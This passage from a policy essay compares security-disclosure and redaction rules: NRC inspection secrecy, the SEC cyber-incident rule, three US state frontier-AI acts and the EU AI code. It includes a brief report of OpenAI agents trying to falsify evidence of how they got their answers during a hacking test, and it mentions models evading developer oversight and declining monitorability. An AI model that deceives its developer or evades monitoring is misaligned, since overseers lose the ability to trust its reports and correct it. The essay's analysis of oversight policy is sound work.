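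In 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a standard of withholding information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". The commissioners later replaced this with information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in an attack. Nearly any fact about a plant's security could be useful to somebody, so the new standard covered far more. In August 2004 the NRC withdrew all its security inspection results. In *Public Citizen Questions*, its reply to a consumer group, the agency said it had realized in hindsight how much of what it used to publish could help an attacker.

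| Period | What the public could read about security inspections | What the NRC withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Findings, violations and ratings for each plant, and inspection schedules | Specific protective measures, such as alarm layouts and guard plans |
| From August 2004 | General results for the whole industry, in an annual report | All results for individual plants |
| From May 2006 | The annual report, and the cover letter of each plant's inspection report | Details of the findings, and schedules |

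The last arrangement has remained in place. NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, a web page last updated in June 2025, provides the cover letters but no details of the findings. The NRC gives vetted readers more information. Since 2005 it has promptly told state and federal police and emergency planners when a plant's security performance changes, because they might have to respond to an attack there.

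The NRC's annual security report consists mostly of totals. Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Regulators Make Annual Security Report Available to Public* (2008) reports 199 inspections and 122 findings in one year, 117 of very low significance and five of low to moderate significance. According to the trade magazine POWER, the NRC ran 23 exercises in 2014 in which a mock attacking force tried to reach a plant's vital equipment, and the guards failed once. The magazine contrasted this with the TSA's results, but the two sets of tests measured quite different things.

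These totals are fairly safe to publish. An attacker who reads that guards won 22 of 23 exercises gets little encouragement and doesn't learn where they lost. But people who live near a plant can't learn that either.

The NRC has less need to publish details than the TSA's inspector general because it has power over the plants. It expects them to fix any potentially significant weakness promptly or put other protection in place. An inspector general can only recommend changes, so public pressure matters more for shortening *T*, the time to repair.

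Secrecy meant to protect security has also kept ordinary safety information from the public. In 2004, after the Department of Energy raised security concerns about certain plants that make nuclear fuel, the NRC stopped publishing any of their inspection results, including those about safety. In 2007 the commissioners told staff to redact and release many of the safety documents. For about three years, people living near those plants knew less about accidental failures, such as leaking pipes and faulty valves, because of a policy directed at attackers.

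### What five disclosure rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a similar compromise for publicly traded companies in its July 2023 rule on cyber incidents. A company must announce a material incident, roughly one that matters to investors, within four business days of deciding that it is material. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details about its systems, weaknesses and planned response if publishing them would hinder its response or repairs. The US Attorney General can also delay an announcement that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

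Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The acts define these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

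In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

| Rule | What a company must publish | What it may withhold | Who gets the full version | Who checks what it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Material cyber incidents | Technical details that would hinder response or repair | Nobody, under the rule itself | SEC staff can question an announcement |
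| California's SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Whatever it has to redact to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | Nobody routinely, but a state office may require developers to send it their frameworks | Nobody routinely |
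| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | The same as in California | An independent auditor | The auditor, from 2028 |
| EU code | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office can compare the two versions |

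As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state acts in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. But its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only in 2028. In Europe, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

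None of the five rules requires a company to list its monitoring gaps for the public. The state acts require a framework to cover the risk that a model will evade its developer's oversight, but a developer can meet that requirement by describing its procedures. A developer has to disclose a decline in monitorability, like the one OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra, only as far as it affects a summary of catastrophic risk.

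The public can see less about gaps in how developers monitor their internal use. Under all three acts, a developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records laws.

Developers must report only incidents that meet a high threshold. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring can count without such harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

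OpenAI published an account of what its agents did in July 2026, though it is unclear whether they met that definition. The agents tried to falsify evidence about how they had obtained their answers, but they were taking a hacking test, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, but a regulator could reply that it was designed to elicit attacks on software, not deception.

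If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The public will see only anonymous, combined information about these reports, in annual publications due to start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Whether anyone checks the redactions

The redaction clauses in the three state acts use almost identical wording. A developer may redact only what is "necessary" on one of the listed grounds. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the redacted text for five years. But it has to give that description only to the extent that the concerns behind the redaction permit, so it can argue that even the reason is too sensitive to publish.

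California's act gives no official a routine right to read the redacted text. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes a noncompliant document, and could presumably demand the original in court, but would first need grounds for suspicion. An employee could provide them. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and an unnecessary redaction would be a violation. New York's amended act has no such protection.

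New York's lawmakers first passed a stronger check. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version passed in 2025 entitled the attorney general to see the full safety protocol on request. That version also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended act contains neither requirement. It lets the new state office make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but doesn't specify whether the office would get the unredacted text.

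The law firm Akerman concludes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks, and that Illinois is trying to add one. The Illinois auditor gets the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the redaction clause, so a proper audit will have to check whether the redactions were necessary.

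The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, much as OpenAI set the terms for METR's investigation. It then redacts the auditor's report before publishing it. If the auditor objects to a redaction, the developer could therefore redact part of that objection too, but only on one of the permitted grounds.

State officials can punish the developer, but they receive the same redacted report as the public, and if they ask for access, the act again gives it to them "with redactions". The one outsider entitled to the full text has no power to punish the developer. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but no clause requires a developer to provide one.

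Developers that sign the EU code give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The same office can then compare the originals with the public summaries and enforce the AI Act. However, the code doesn't tell it to review every redaction, and whether it does will depend partly on its staff and time.

### Security as a pretext

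Anyone who may withhold information for security can also use that right to hide embarrassing information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives reason to suspect this, because the agency withdrew findings it had twice judged safe to publish. Writing for the same group in *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11*, Lyman (2011) accepts that some information needs protection but says the NRC "cast an overly broad net". People who wrote to the agency in 2004 called the withdrawal "blackening", according to NRC (2004).

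None of this proves that the NRC had a bad motive. Its officials might sincerely have become more cautious after September 2001, and they had far more to fear from an attack than from a complaint about secrecy. An outsider can rarely tell excessive caution from concealment, since the published text looks the same in both cases.

In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies a total of about $7 million for playing down how a hack through the software supplier SolarWinds had affected them. The companies made those statements before the 2023 rule, but the cases show that some companies will minimise an incident when they write the only public account of it.

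Trade secrets are a particular problem in the state AI acts because a developer can redact them even if they would be useless to an attacker, as may be true of some figures that OpenAI removed from METR's report. When the stated reason is "trade secret", a reader can't tell whether the passage had anything to do with security.

Auditors can discourage abuse without checking every redaction. If a fifth of a developer's redactions are unjustified and an auditor examines ten at random, the chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Sampling deters abuse only if the developer doesn't choose the sample and a finding has consequences. In all three states, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later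 violations.

Another safeguard is to decide what to publish before seeing the results. Suppose the TSA published its failure rate only when it was below 20 per cent, and that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely beforehand. Anyone who knew this would infer from silence that the failure rate was about 60 per cent on average. The TSA would reveal its weakness to attackers and also appear to hide it from the public. The NRC's annual report is better in this respect because the law requires it whether the results are good or bad.

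Secrecy should also end when the reason for it does. The SEC's exception covers details that would hinder a company's response or repair, so its justification ends once the repair is complete, though the rule doesn't require the company to publish those details afterwards. The state acts set no time limit, so a developer that redacts a monitoring gap in January and closes it in March can leave the passage blank for good. An embargo on a software flaw, by contrast, normally ends in publication.

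### What outsiders can do with a summary

Outsiders can use a summary to press for a repair, but they usually need the details to watch the gap themselves. In the earlier car park example, there are 28.8 harmful events if the operator stays silent for three years and makes no repair. Suppose the operator instead announces that one of its ten areas has no camera, without saying which. Thieves have to search for the area, so attempts rise only from two a year to four. Tenants have to spread their attention over all ten areas, so they raise *d*, the share of events caught, only from 0.2 to 0.23. If they knew which area it was, they would raise it to 0.5.

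| What the operator does | Camera after one year | No camera for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 12 × 0.8 × 1 = 9.6 | 12 × 0.8 × 3 = 28.8 |
| Publishes a summary | 14 × 0.77 × 1 = 10.8 | 14 × 0.77 × 3 = 32.3 |
| Publishes the location | 50 × 0.5 × 1 = 25 | 50 × 0.5 × 3 = 75 |

With these invented numbers, publishing the summary does slightly more harm than silence if it has no effect on the repair date. If it brings the repair forward from three years to one, it prevents nearly two thirds of the harm. The summary is worth publishing if it brings the repair forward by at least four months. Publishing the location attracts many more thieves, so it has to bring the repair forward by almost two years to be worthwhile.

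But pressure works best when outsiders can see whether the operator has fixed the gap. Tenants who know about the north stairwell can look for the new camera, while those who have read only the summary have to trust the operator's word that the gap is closed, unless the police or the insurer checks the plan again and reports the result. The public is in the same position with the TSA's three undisclosed recommendations.

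Some readers can do more than press for repairs because they have their own records to check, as OpenAI's investigators did when Hugging Face first disclosed its intrusion. A customer who learns from an SEC filing that a supplier was broken into during a certain week can check its own network records from that week. An airline passenger has no such records, so they can't do much with a failure rate.

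A summary can also be enough if everyone should take the same precaution regardless of where the flaw is, as with PHP's advance notice of its patch. For a monitoring gap in an AI agent, the equivalent would be a warning to customers to keep separate records of the agent's commands until a certain date. Customers would not need to know which behaviour the monitor misses, and the warning would be of little use to a thief or a model.

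Customers need figures to interpret a monitor's clean results, as with Astra, but the state acts require only summaries of assessments and results. A developer whose monitor had become much less reliable could write that monitoring "remains an important safeguard", which would be true but give customers almost no information. All three acts forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but proving that such a sentence is misleading would require the missing figures.
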